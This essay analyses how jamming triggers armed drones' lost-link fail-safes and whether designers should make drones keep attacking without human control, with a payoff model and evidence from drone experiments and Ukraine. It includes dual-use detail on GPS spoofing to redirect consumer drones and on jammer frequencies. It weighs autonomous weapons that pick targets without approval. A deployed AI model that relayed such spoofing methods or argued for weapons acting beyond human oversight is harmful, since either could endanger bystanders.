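# How enemies can exploit the fail-safe behaviour of jammed drones

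## How armed drones are controlled and what they do when contact is lost

An armed drone is an aircraft with no crew on board that carries a weapon or serves as one. A person usually flies it from a distance by radio, watching the picture from its camera. An enemy can block this connection by transmitting enough noise on the right frequencies, and the drone then follows instructions that its makers or operators stored in it before takeoff. Many drones are instructed to fly home or land, which is sensible after an accidental loss of contact, but in war it may let an opponent with a jammer turn back an attack without shooting anything down. This gives designers a reason to build drones that go on attacking with nobody in control. How strong that reason is depends first on which signals a drone needs and how much its stored instructions let it do without them.

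### The command link and satellite navigation

The command link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries a person's commands to a drone and sends back the aircraft's position, condition and camera picture. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small drone's link usually runs at 2.4 or 5.8 gigahertz, in bands shared with Wi-Fi. Some drones use a mobile-phone network instead, so that they can fly beyond the operator's sight.

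A receiver on board the drone automatically calculates its position from the signals of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, or a similar system. Most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a route, stay inside a permitted area and return home, according to Sharifi and colleagues, though some also have inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own accelerations and turns.

A drone that loses only its command link can still determine its position and fly any route in its memory, including the route home. If it loses only satellite navigation, its pilot can still steer by the camera. Losing both signals is worse than the two losses added together because each is the other's fallback. PX4, an open-source autopilot for civil drones, responds to the double loss in steps, according to its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. The drone first tries to return, which requires a valid position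 and a stored home point. If it can't return, it lands, which requires only a local estimate of its position. If it can't do that either, it descends. A drone from the Chinese manufacturer DJI that is commanded to return during a GPS outage may drift on the wind and land wherever it happens to be, according to DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*, a guide for civil pilots.

ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, can fly a drone home without GPS by dead reckoning, which means estimating its present position from its last known one and its movement since. Under ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, the drone turns for home 7 to 10 seconds after GPS fails, and it lands if it has not arrived within a set time. DroneXL puts the realistic limit for such flight at 10 to 30 seconds. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers 200 to 600 metres in that time, so one that is several kilometres out gets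 only part of the way home.

The Skydio 2, a small American drone, can use its cameras to return to its launch point without GPS, according to its maker, Skydio. But cameras need visible detail to navigate by. DJI's manuals for its enterprise drones, as reported by DroneXL, put the working range of their downward vision at roughly half a metre to 30 metres above the ground, in at least 15 lux of light, and the system fails over water, snow or featureless pavement.

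### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming means transmitting noise so that a receiver cannot pick up its command link or satellite-navigation signal. Spoofing means transmitting false signals, usually satellite-navigation signals, that the receiver accepts as real. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) puts the two in different classes of attack. Jamming interferes with the traffic between the drone and its command centre, while GPS spoofing changes how the drone itself behaves and can let an attacker redirect and steal it. Sharifi and colleagues use "jammer" more broadly, including some devices that imitate valid control messages, which is closer to spoofing in the strict sense.

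An autopilot's lost-link response begins when the signal is lost. In PX4, the stored response starts once the connection to the ground station has been down for a set time. This mechanism doesn't identify the cause, so a hill between the drone and its pilot has the same effect as an enemy transmitter. GPS reception can also fail without enemy action, for example because of a nearby phone mast or a badly shielded video transmitter.

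A convincing spoofed navigation signal may not trigger a fail-safe response, because the drone detects no loss of signal. The drone continues on its route, or its return, using a false position. An enemy who jams the command link and spoofs the navigation signal could in principle capture a drone while its autopilot is trying to fly home.

### Eight lost-link behaviours

Lost-link behaviour is what a drone is programmed to do when its command link fails. In civil aviation, it mainly has to be predictable. The US Federal Aviation Administration's definition of a lost link, reprinted in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, includes the expectation that the aircraft will perform "a predictable or planned maneuver". Guidance for American air traffic controllers, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, calls for a procedure that gives at least the route, the altitudes, the points where the aircraft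 will circle, and the places where its crew will end the flight if they cannot recover it. A student project, George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, argued for standard procedures because manufacturers and operators all used different ones, and controllers could not easily foresee what an aircraft would do.

An armed drone has more options than a civil one when it loses contact. Suppose a small quadcopter with a warhead is flying at 20 metres a second, one kilometre short of an enemy artillery piece and five kilometres from its own crew, when a jammer near the gun cuts its command link. It needs 50 seconds to reach the gun and a little over four minutes to get home. Satellite navigation still works at first. The drone might be programmed to do any of the following.

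1. Hover. The drone stops in the air and waits for the link to come back. (A fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop, circles.) PX4 by default does this for some seconds before most other responses, so that the operator has time to notice and step in. If the jammer stays on, the battery runs down and a second stored instruction has to take over.

2. Land. The drone comes down where it is, a kilometre from the gun and possibly in front of enemy soldiers, who can walk over and collect it.

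3. Return. It turns round. Somewhere on the way it may leave the jammer's reach, and the operator can then regain control and perhaps try again. If the jammer blocks satellite navigation as well, and the drone has only dead reckoning to fall back on, it covers perhaps 600 of the 5,000 metres and lands.

4. Disarm. The warhead becomes unable to explode. The drone still has to come down somewhere, so disarming makes sense mainly in combination with another item on the list. (In PX4 the same word means that the motors stop at once, and a multicopter then falls.)

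5. Self-destruct. The drone destroys itself in the air or on the ground. The enemy gets only wreckage, and the gun is unharmed. Civil autopilots have a milder relative of this, flight termination, which turns off the flight controls and can release a parachute.

6. Continue the route. The drone flies on to its next waypoint. In 50 seconds it is over the gun, where it may take pictures, and it may come out of the jammed area on the far side, but it does not attack. Even a civil drone can do this, since PX4 lets its owner set it to ignore a lost link. Without satellite navigation, however, the drone has the same trouble as on the way home: 30 seconds of dead reckoning end 400 metres short of the gun.

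7. Finish an attack on a marked target. If the operator had already marked the gun in the camera picture, onboard tracking (target lock) steers the drone into it, and needs no satellite signal for those last seconds if the camera can hold the gun in view. If the operator had not marked it yet, which is quite possible when the gun is still a speck a kilometre away, there is nothing to finish and the drone needs some other instruction.

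8. Search for new targets. The drone flies to the area, compares what its sensors pick up with stored descriptions of targets, and attacks a match. That may be the same gun, a different gun, or a piece of farm machinery with the wrong outline.

The order of the first five is partly a matter of preference. PX4's developers rank the autopilot's fail-safe actions by severity and put returning before landing, and a military designer might choose a different order again.

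### Where fail-safe ends and fail-operational begins

The important distinction is between fail-safe and fail-operational defaults. A fail-safe default ends the attack when the link is lost, and the category includes everything from hovering to self-destruction. A fail-operational default, such as continuing the route, carries on with the mission, which for an armed drone may include the attack. "Safe" refers to the people whom the weapon might otherwise hit by mistake, not to the drone, since self-destruction counts as fail-safe. Hovering is the least clear case because the attack can resume when the link returns, but a person is then in control.

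A fail-operational drone that "continues" after losing contact may have any of three levels of authority. It may be allowed to keep following its route. It may be allowed to finish an attack that a person has already ordered on a marked target, though that person can no longer call it off. Or it may be allowed to search for new targets and decide itself whether to attack them. Someone who argues that jammed drones should "carry on" could mean any of these, and an argument for letting a drone follow its route does little to support letting it choose targets.

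Some drones fly to coordinates that the crew entered before launch and explode there. They belong with the second grant, although the human decision comes earlier for these drones and possibly nobody has looked at the place since.

US policy draws a line between the second grant and the third. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The operator may select a single target or a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. So a jammed drone that picks one tank out of the column its operator chose is still semi-autonomous, while a drone that attacks any tank of the right type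 is autonomous. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the 2023 policy within 90 days.

Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that crashes into its target, could pursue an already selected target after losing contact, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's opponent in the war, and an ability to select targets is weaker evidence than a record of having done so.

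A drone's category depends on more than its equipment. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets by themselves, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. Jamming prevents the operator of such a drone from approving an attack but leaves the drone able to carry one out. Its lost-link setting then determines whether it stops or attacks.

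### One-way and reusable drones

A one-way attack drone, such as the Switchblade or the quadcopter in the example, destroys itself when it strikes its target. A reusable armed drone releases its weapons and returns to fly again. One such drone is the American MQ-9 Reaper, a large aircraft that carries missiles and bombs and lands on a runway.

Returning is an attractive default for a reusable drone. The crew loses one mission but keeps the aircraft, its sensors and any weapons still on board, and can send it out again the next day. Returning makes less sense for a one-way drone, because its crew had already accepted the loss of the airframe when they launched it. They give up the strike that was the drone's only purpose, and they save a fairly cheap machine only if it can land intact. The drone also brings a warhead, perhaps a live one, back to the people who sent it.

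An army has more to gain from recovering a one-way drone if it is short of drones or the drone is expensive. Any army may also want to keep its equipment out of enemy hands, but self-destruction does that about as well as returning the drone. With a cheap one-way drone, there is little property to protect, so the main reason to end the attack when the link fails is the risk of hitting someone or something the operator did not mean to hit.

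## The argument that a predictable fail-safe lets an enemy win by jamming alone

A fail-safe default gives the enemy some control over when attacks end. If the artillery crew in the earlier example know that every quadcopter of that type turns round when it loses contact, they can leave a jammer running and save their ammunition. The quadcopter's designers can foresee this and may decide that the next version should fly on and strike.

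### The argument in six premises

1. The enemy can cut the drone's command link.
2. The enemy can learn or guess what the drone will do next.
3. That response takes the drone out of the fight.
4. Jamming a drone costs the enemy less than shooting it down.
5. A fail-safe default therefore invites jamming. The enemy jams more than it would if the drones carried on without contact.
6. Designers who foresee this choose fail-operational defaults.

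Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical, and engineers can test them with a drone, a jammer and a price list. Premise 2 is partly empirical, but it also depends on how well each side keeps and discovers secrets, because an army can hide its drones' settings or change them between missions. Premises 5 and 6 are strategic because they concern what each side will choose, given what it expects of the other. Engineers can confirm in a field trial that a jammed drone goes home, but not that the enemy would have left the jammer off if the owner had set the drone to attack.

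Civil drones are the easiest to predict because their makers publish the fail-safe settings. Some counter-drone engineers already rely on this predictability. *Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target With Multiple Agents* (2023) describes a team of drones that pursue an intruder, track it by radar and jam it. The design assumes that uninterrupted jamming will trigger the intruder's fail-safe and end its mission. This assumption is based on two claims, that most non-military drones have such a procedure and that the same research group confirmed automatic landing in an earlier experiment. Neither claim is much evidence of how a drone that an army has programmed for itself would respond. To find out, the enemy would have to watch such drones under jamming or take a captured one apart.

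A fail-safe that lands a drone in front of enemy soldiers takes it out of the fight for good, whereas one that makes it return takes it out only until its crew send it back. Removing the fail-safe isn't enough to solve the problem, because a drone with no stored response may crash, as a small Crazyflie did in *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024). A drone also needs to navigate and find its target alone to benefit from a fail-operational default.

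The claim about cost has some support. *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)* (2020), a survey of ways to stop drones, lists low cost, light weight and small size as the advantages of radio jamming. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, puts the price of a device that disrupts GPS at a few dozen dollars. But a device that confuses one nearby receiver is far less capable than the equipment needed to jam military radios and protect a gun battery. The purchase price may also be the wrong figure to compare. NDU Press (2024) recommends that a drone defence include several means of interception, including guns and jammers, and an army that already owns both will compare the cost of using each.

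Premise 5 is not enough to support premise 6. A designer who expects jamming could strengthen the link, vary the drone's response so that the enemy can't rely on it, or accept some failed missions. A fail-operational default makes sense only if the drone hits its targets often enough and makes few enough mistakes without supervision, or if the choice persuades the enemy to stop jamming.

### Who has made the argument

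Behzadan gave an early warning about part of this problem in a 2017 computer security paper, *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks*. The paper listed attacks on groups of drones that researchers had not yet investigated, including the manipulation of fault detection. Drones typically hover after a temporary fault, return to base after a persistent one, and destroy themselves after a fatal one such as capture. Behzadan pointed out that these automatic responses give attackers another weakness to exploit. If a brief loss of contact makes a drone hover, an enemy can jam the link to hold it in place, which makes it easier to shoot down or seize. Worse, an enemy can feed false readings to a military drone's sensors so that the drone falsely detects a capture and destroys itself.

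Behzadan also noted that hovering and returning serve as defences against false navigation signals, so the same response can protect a drone from one attack and expose it to another. The paper reports no experiments on this. In its hovering example, the enemy still needs a gun or a net, so jamming alone does not defeat the drone. Behzadan does not recommend drones that continue their attacks when jammed.

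A year later, *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) similarly argued that someone can deliberately cut a civil drone's communications and, depending on its fail-safe program, bring it down or steal its payload or the aircraft itself. Both papers cover the first three premises fairly well, but neither covers how designers would react if enemies did this regularly.

Military writers have mostly made a simpler case for autonomy, which is that weapons need to work without communication links because those links are fragile. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) gave jamming as one of several reasons why governments might build autonomous weapons. It also said that the greater challenge was to make sure such systems "fail safe" when they fail. It discussed failures caused by malfunctions and hacking, but not the possibility that an enemy might trigger the safe failure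 deliberately. Kelsey Atherton, writing for the defence news site C4ISRNET in 2018, called remotely piloted aircraft an anomaly made possible by open skies and described autonomy as an adaptation to a battlefield full of radio interference.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre asked whether drones whose communications are jammed will go home, take pictures, strike fixed targets that people approved in advance, or fire at targets that nobody has approved. He gave no single answer, and wrote that engineers were already programming the software. He looked at CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA for groups of drones that cooperate under jamming. Its public documents led him to conclude that CODE appeared to leave room for drones to attack unexpected threats without asking first. He was discussing what people will permit the drones to do, and did not argue that sending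 them home would attract more jamming.

Later advocates have been more insistent. Swope (2024), in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, cites the jamming in Ukraine to argue for weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, and makes the fragile-link claim directly: "If remotely operated machines are cut off, they do not work." Goncharuk, whose company develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, argues that a weapon without a dependable link needs enough onboard intelligence to complete the mission alone. QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a repost of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose, and reports that drones on both sides in Ukraine increasingly continue on their stored programming when jamming cuts them off.

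One response to the same worry is to have jammed drones scout instead of attacking. Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, imagines jammed drones that search assigned areas, note where targets are, and fly back until they can report to their operators.

The full argument differs from the fragile-link one because it makes the amount of jamming depend on the drone's default. If links are merely fragile, the designer takes the amount of interference as given, like bad weather, and chooses the default that works best in it. In the full argument, the enemy watches how the drones behave and adjusts its jamming. A drone that reliably goes home attracts more jamming, and one that attacks anyway may attract less. Unlike the fragile-link argument, the full argument could therefore give a designer a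 reason to choose "attack" even if attacking gives worse results than returning every time the link fails.

Advocates of autonomy mostly leave out the claim that a predictable fail-safe invites jamming. Another Modern War Institute article, which proposes that weapons lose permissions as their evidence degrades, comes closest to stating the full argument, but rejects it. It raises the objection that an enemy who knows about the scheme will jam continuously and create a sanctuary, an area that the weapons cannot attack. It then argues that this is not a reason to leave the weapons' permissions unchanged.

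Nuclear planners faced a similar problem earlier. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, described an "always/never" dilemma, in which leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they order their use and never go off otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. If crews cannot fire without a code from the capital, an enemy has a reason to strike the capital or its communications first, in the hope of preventing retaliation. Letting crews fire after they lose contact removes that reason but makes a launch that nobody ordered more likely. A fail-safe drone likewise favours "never", while a fail-operational drone favours "always". The comparison is limited because a nuclear crew that has lost contact can wait, look for other evidence and disobey, while a drone has only its stored instructions. A single unordered nuclear launch might also be an unlimited disaster,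 whereas armies launch drones in very large numbers and can expect some rate of error, which they have to weigh against the targets they hit.

### A worked example

A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when the argument holds. An attacker sets its drones to either "return" or "continue" if jammed, then launches them against an enemy. The enemy knows the setting and decides whether to jam.

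Jamming cuts the link nine times in ten (p = 0.9). A drone hits its target with a probability of 0.8 if the link works and 0.5 if it continues alone. A hit is worth 10 to the attacker and −10 to the enemy. A drone that comes home is worth 1. A drone that continues alone also has a 5 per cent chance (w = 0.05) of making a wrongful attack, for instance on a bus or on the attacker's own troops, which lowers the attacker's payoff by 100. Supervised drones make no such mistakes in the model, an assumption that favours supervision.

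Without jamming, the enemy's expected loss per drone is 0.8 × 10 = 8, whatever the fail-safe setting. A drone set to "return" can hit only if the jamming fails, so jamming it reduces the expected loss by 7.2, to 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. A drone set to "continue" still hits half the time after losing contact, so jamming it reduces the expected loss by only 2.7, to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3.

Suppose jamming costs the enemy 4 per drone. Jamming saves the enemy 7.2 if the drone is set to "return" but only 2.7 if it is set to "continue", so the enemy jams only the drones set to "return". The attacker then expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 from each drone set to "return", and 8 from each drone set to "continue", because the enemy does not jam those.

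The "continue" setting is much better here, but only because it discourages the enemy from jamming. A drone that actually loses contact would do better to return, since it is worth 1 if it returns and 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 0 if it continues. The following table gives this case and two variations, with the attacker's expected gain per drone in the last two columns.

| Cost of jamming, per drone | Chance of a wrongful attack | Which drones the enemy jams | Gain from "return" | Gain from "continue" |
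|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | only those set to "return" | 1.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 5% | all | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2% | all | 1.7 | 3.5 |

### Commitment, swarm size and error rate

The attacker in the first row benefits from committing in advance to do something it would rather not do when the time comes. Such commitments are often hard to believe, because people can change their minds. Here a change of mind would have no effect, because jamming stops the operator from reaching the drone. But the enemy has to know about the setting, so an attacker who keeps it secret loses the benefit.

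An attacker might also bluff by announcing "continue" and secretly setting some drones to "return". In the example, if a quarter of the drones would return and the enemy cannot tell which, jamming saves the enemy about 3.8 per drone on average, which is less than the cost of 4. Once the share passes roughly 29 per cent, jamming is worthwhile again. The enemy can estimate the share by jamming a few drones and watching what they do, so a bluff probably wouldn't last through a long war.

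In the second row, one jammer covers two drones instead of one, so its running cost of 4 falls to 2 per drone, if it can reach both. Since 2 is less than 2.7, the enemy now jams under either setting, and the attacker who chose "continue" gets the wrongful attacks without the deterrence. The attacker's gain is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, less than half of what "return" would have brought. This weakens the argument, because armies want to send drones in large groups, which lowers the cost of jamming each one. The deterrent works best for a single drone against a jammer that is expensive to run.

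Once the enemy jams everything, the choice between "continue" and "return" depends on how the drone performs alone, which is the question the fragile-link writers were asking. With a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful attack, a drone that continues after losing contact is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and the attacker expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5. The two settings score equally when that chance is 4 per cent. Out of 1,000 drones under jamming, 900 would lose contact, and at 2 per cent 18 of those would make a wrongful attack. "Continue" still scores higher in the model because each wrongful attack counts as the loss of ten hits. If each counted as 25, "return" would score higher, and people who agree about every technical fact could still disagree about which weight to use.

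The drone's accuracy without its operator also affects both the enemy's choice and the attacker's. At a jamming cost of 4, the enemy refrains from jamming only if the drone's chance of hitting its target without a link is above about 0.36. A less accurate drone does not deter jamming, so its owner accepts the risk of wrongful attacks for very little benefit.

### What the example leaves out

The enemy in the model can only jam or do nothing, but the argument compares jamming with shooting, and adding a gun changes the result. Suppose the gun costs 6 per drone and also stops nine drones in ten. Against "continue", the enemy shoots instead of jamming, spending 6 to save 7.2. The attacker then expects only 0.8, because it loses the drones as well as the hits. Against "return", the enemy uses the cheaper jammer and the attacker expects 1.7, as before. "Return" is therefore better for the attacker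 even though jamming is cheaper than shooting, as premise 4 requires. Choosing "continue" does make the enemy spend 6 instead of 4, which could matter in a long war of attrition, but the attacker gains 8 only if shooting is also too expensive or too unreliable to be worthwhile.

The model treats the cost of jamming as fixed, but in war it can rise or fall. A jammer gives away its position when it transmits, and Swope reports that Ukrainian forces appear to be attacking Russian jammers with munitions that home in on their signals, which raises the cost. The cost can fall when an army is already jamming a whole sector for other reasons, because jamming one more drone then adds nothing to it. Swope expects autonomous weapons to make Russia and China more willing to jam the entire radio spectrum, since they will not need it for their own weapons. If so, the spread of fail-operational drones could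 lead to more jamming, which would weaken the deterrent that is supposed to justify them.

The chance of a wrongful attack, also assumed to be fixed, may change too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which asks the US Congress to require human involvement in decisions to kill, argues that the fragility of current AI is most dangerous in the conditions where autonomy is most useful, including the loss of communications. An error rate measured in trials with a working link might therefore understate the rate under jamming. The enemy could also try to raise the rate, for example with decoys.

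Links also fail by accident. If one drone in ten lost contact because of a hill or a faulty antenna, and the enemy still chose not to jam, the attacker in the first row would expect 7.2 from "continue" instead of 8. That loss is modest, but some of the drones that lost contact would make wrongful attacks even though no enemy had jammed them.

The model treats harm to people whom a drone hits by mistake only as a loss to the attacker. If those people live on the enemy's side of the front, the enemy has a further reason not to jam, and the attacker would be using the danger to them to help deter jamming. The side that jams may also have duties. Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* discusses how the rules on choosing targets apply when one side interferes with the other's weapons.

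Finally, the model treats "continue" as a single setting, although it could mean finishing an attack on a target that a person has already marked or searching for a new one. The two may have very different error rates and hit rates. The model also combines two separate events, the jammer breaking the link and the drone then doing what the enemy expects, into a single probability that jamming works.

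## How reliably jamming triggers a drone's fail-safe

The model combines two events, the loss of the link and the drone's response, which need separate evidence. Most of the evidence about breaking links comes from the war in Ukraine, while researchers have tested the response mostly on consumer drones.

### Experiments on consumer drones

The most detailed experiments are in *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), a paper from KAIST, a South Korean university. The team wanted a way to move hostile drones away from airports and military bases, because making a drone hover or land by jamming it does little good if it carries explosives and is already above the building under protection. They studied what drones do when satellite navigation fails, and whether a defender could use that response to steer them elsewhere.

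Researchers tested the DJI Phantom 3 Standard, the DJI Phantom 4, the Parrot Bebop 2 and the 3DR Solo. While each drone followed a stored route, they transmitted false GPS signals strong enough to make its receiver lose the real ones. All four drones left their routes and switched to a mode that does not use GPS, in which they hovered or held their altitude. Once their receivers had accepted the false signals, the DJI drones went on hovering but relied on the false position. The Bebop resumed its route after about a minute, and the Solo ignored GPS until its pilot chose another mode.

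Noh and colleagues then used these responses to redirect the drones. In ten flights each, the Phantom 3 stayed within about 19 degrees of the intended direction, the Bebop within 10 and the Phantom 4 within 3. The researchers redirected the Solo only in simulation, where the error stayed below 9 degrees. They knew which model they were facing and, for the Bebop, also its destination, which a real defender would have to estimate.

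The responses were therefore predictable only to someone who could tell the models apart. The team also did not jam the command link in its experiments. It assumed that a separate jammer had already cut the link, and that terrorists who expected such a jammer would send their drones on autopilot. The second assumption is a small-scale version of premise 6, but it is not an observation of what any terrorists did.

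*Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* tested jamming of the command link on a single Crazyflie 2.1, a miniature quadcopter. Under continuous jamming, the drone crashed when a computer program was flying it, but when a person was flying it, it held the last command and stayed in the air. The study describes the computer-controlled mode as autonomous, but the program sent its instructions over the same radio link, so this kind of autonomy gave no protection against jamming. Even an enemy who recognised the drone as a Crazyflie would need to know whether a person or a program was flying it to predict how it would respond.

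The simulated pursuit in *Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target With Multiple Agents* is weaker evidence, because it measures only how well the pursuers keep a manoeuvring intruder within reach of their jammers. The paper also assumes that an intruder without satellite navigation will land, but all four of the Korean team's drones hovered or held altitude when they lost GPS, and that team could not find a consumer drone that landed.

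Fail-safes can also go wrong without enemy interference. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a poll of 774 owners of one popular drone. Nearly a third had had a drone fly away from them at some point, and 122 of those owners never saw it again. The paper's own search of online forums suggested that the return function was the most common cause, because impatient owners took off before the drone had stored its new home point and it headed for an old one. Forum posts can't reliably show how often this happens, but an enemy with a jammer benefits equally whichever home point the drone flies to.

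### What consumer drones can show about military ones

Consumer drones are unusually easy to study because anyone can buy one and test it, and another drone of the same model with the same settings will probably respond in the same way. They also use unencrypted civil GPS signals, which are much easier to imitate than the encrypted signal that military receivers can use.

The open literature contains little about how military drones respond to jamming. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, in *SoK* (2026), reviewed 1,899 studies on the security of uncrewed vehicles, but had to leave out classified intelligence and manufacturers' private evaluations of military systems. Even the results for civil drones are hard to compare. Sharifi and colleagues cite demonstrations in which modest interference pushed commercial multicopters into their fail-safe modes, but they point out that researchers have no standard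 benchmark for resistance to jamming, so each study uses its own jammer and measure of success.

Tests on consumer drones therefore show that the weakness exists and how it works. They provide little evidence of how often a military drone would lose its link, or how its owner has programmed it to respond. They are more informative about the many drones in Ukraine that soldiers and small firms build from commercial parts, although the builders can change the software.

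### Iran's capture of an American RQ-170

The best-known claim about a military drone concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth reconnaissance aircraft. In December 2011 Iran announced that it had brought one down, and a few days later it showed a largely intact aircraft on television. The *Christian Science Monitor* then published an interview with an unnamed Iranian engineer, who said that Iranian specialists had jammed the aircraft's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they had then sent it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base in Afghanistan.

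If he was right, Iran cut the link, knew what the aircraft would do without it, and used that response to take the aircraft out of service, which makes this the closest real case to the first three premises of the argument. US officials, however, blamed a malfunction and said they had no sign that hostile action had brought the aircraft down. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said that operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over the west of the country. President Obama later said that the United States had asked for its return.

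Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as flight data or signal recordings. The engineer's claim that the aircraft was jammed is easier to believe than his claim that it was steered with false signals, because noise is simpler to produce than a convincing imitation of an encrypted signal. The false signals would probably have worked only if the aircraft had fallen back on civil GPS, and outsiders do not know whether it could. The aircraft's intact condition does not settle the question either, because a faulty aircraft might also glide down without breaking up.

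Whoever is right, the RQ-170 did not fly back to Afghanistan, as it should have if its return function had worked. The case is therefore poor evidence that jamming alone will send a military drone home. At most, it suggests that a drone following stored instructions is vulnerable to a further attack on its navigation.

### Breaking the link in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides much more evidence about whether an enemy can cut the link at all. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) describes a contest over radio frequencies that began in 2023 and is still going on. It mainly covers FPV (first-person view) drones, which are small, usually one-way aircraft that a pilot steers using the picture from an onboard camera. A jammer has to transmit on the frequency the drone is using, so each side keeps moving to new ones. According to the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov,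 20 per cent of Russian drones in one sector used frequencies between 400 and 490 megahertz, 30 per cent between 720 and 1,020, and the other half between 2,100 and 2,300. A jammer that covered only the 2,100 to 2,300 band would have had no effect on half the drones.

Range also limits jamming. Front-line jammers that transmit in all directions typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, which the quadcopter in the earlier example would cross in 10 to 15 seconds. A directional antenna can reach several kilometres, but its crew has to know where the drone is coming from. Kvertus, a Ukrainian manufacturer, estimates that a dense network along the whole 1,300-kilometre front would need 6,000 jammers and 300 detection systems and cost about $120 million. By August 2025 only a tenth of that money was available. Some poorly trained crews have also hidden antennas in metal boxes or jammed their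 own side's drones.

Jamming can also cut an FPV drone's video without cutting its control link, because the two use separate channels. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's fleet of small drones, but that video remains an acute weakness for both sides. If jamming cuts only the video, the lost-link response may never start, because the autopilot still detects a working control signal. The attack may still fail because the pilot cannot see.

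The jammer's success rate matters to premise 5. In the worked example, successfully jamming a drone set to "return" saves the enemy 8, and trying to jam each drone costs 4, so jamming is worthwhile only if it works more than half the time. An army could therefore remove the incentive to jam, and keep its fail-safe, by changing frequencies quickly enough or by using links that resist jamming, such as fibre-optic cable.

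### What the loss figures count

Published figures for jamming in Ukraine range from 45 to 95 per cent, but they measure different things. In *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*, Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads the electronic warfare department of Ukraine's Ground Forces, says that jamming neutralises more than half of Russian aerial targets. He counts drones that lose control on the way and drones that miss by a considerable distance. He does not explain his method, and he is describing his own service's performance.

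A figure from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, has a clearer basis. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports the group's finding that the share of drones lost to electronic warfare (EW) rose to that level over two months of Russian attacks with Shahed-type drones, which are long-range one-way attack drones of Iranian design. In the Ukrainian air force's reports, "lost" generally means that a drone disappeared from tracking without being shot down. Jamming is a likely cause, but some of these drones may have malfunctioned, and others may have been unarmed decoys that ran out of fuel.

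The highest figure comes from the Ukrainian 7th Air Assault Corps, whose *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) claims that the corps suppresses up to 95 per cent of enemy drones. The corps published the claim on a day honouring electronic warfare specialists, and "up to" could refer to its best week. A Russian counter-drone unit made a similar claim about the fighting around Bakhmut, telling the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones do not reach their targets. The EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* repeats that claim but also cites distance and terrain as causes, so even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure jamming alone.

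Independent estimates are scarcer. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare as a contributing cause. This can't be converted into a loss rate without the number of flights. Losses also varied greatly by place and time. According to Euromaidan Press, one Ukrainian unit first felt the effect of Russian jamming when it moved to Huliaipole, in the south-east, in January 2023. Within two weeks it had three Mavics (small DJI quadcopters) lost or disabled, and a jammed Matrice, a larger DJI model, crashed.

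None of these figures separates drones that carried out a fail-safe from those that crashed or missed. Ukrainska Pravda says that a jammed drone crashes, or returns to base if it has that capability. A cheap FPV drone without satellite navigation generally can't return to base. Most Shahed-type drones fly to coordinates that their crew entered before launch, so a drone that jamming sends off course continues its attack but arrives in the wrong place.

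If a jammed drone crashes because it cannot fly without its pilot, the designer could not have prevented the loss by choosing a different default, since the drone would need new sensors and software to keep flying. Its loss therefore supports the simpler argument that radio links are fragile, rather than the argument that designers chose a predictable fail-safe. High loss figures are strong evidence that jamming works, but weak evidence that fail-safes are the reason.

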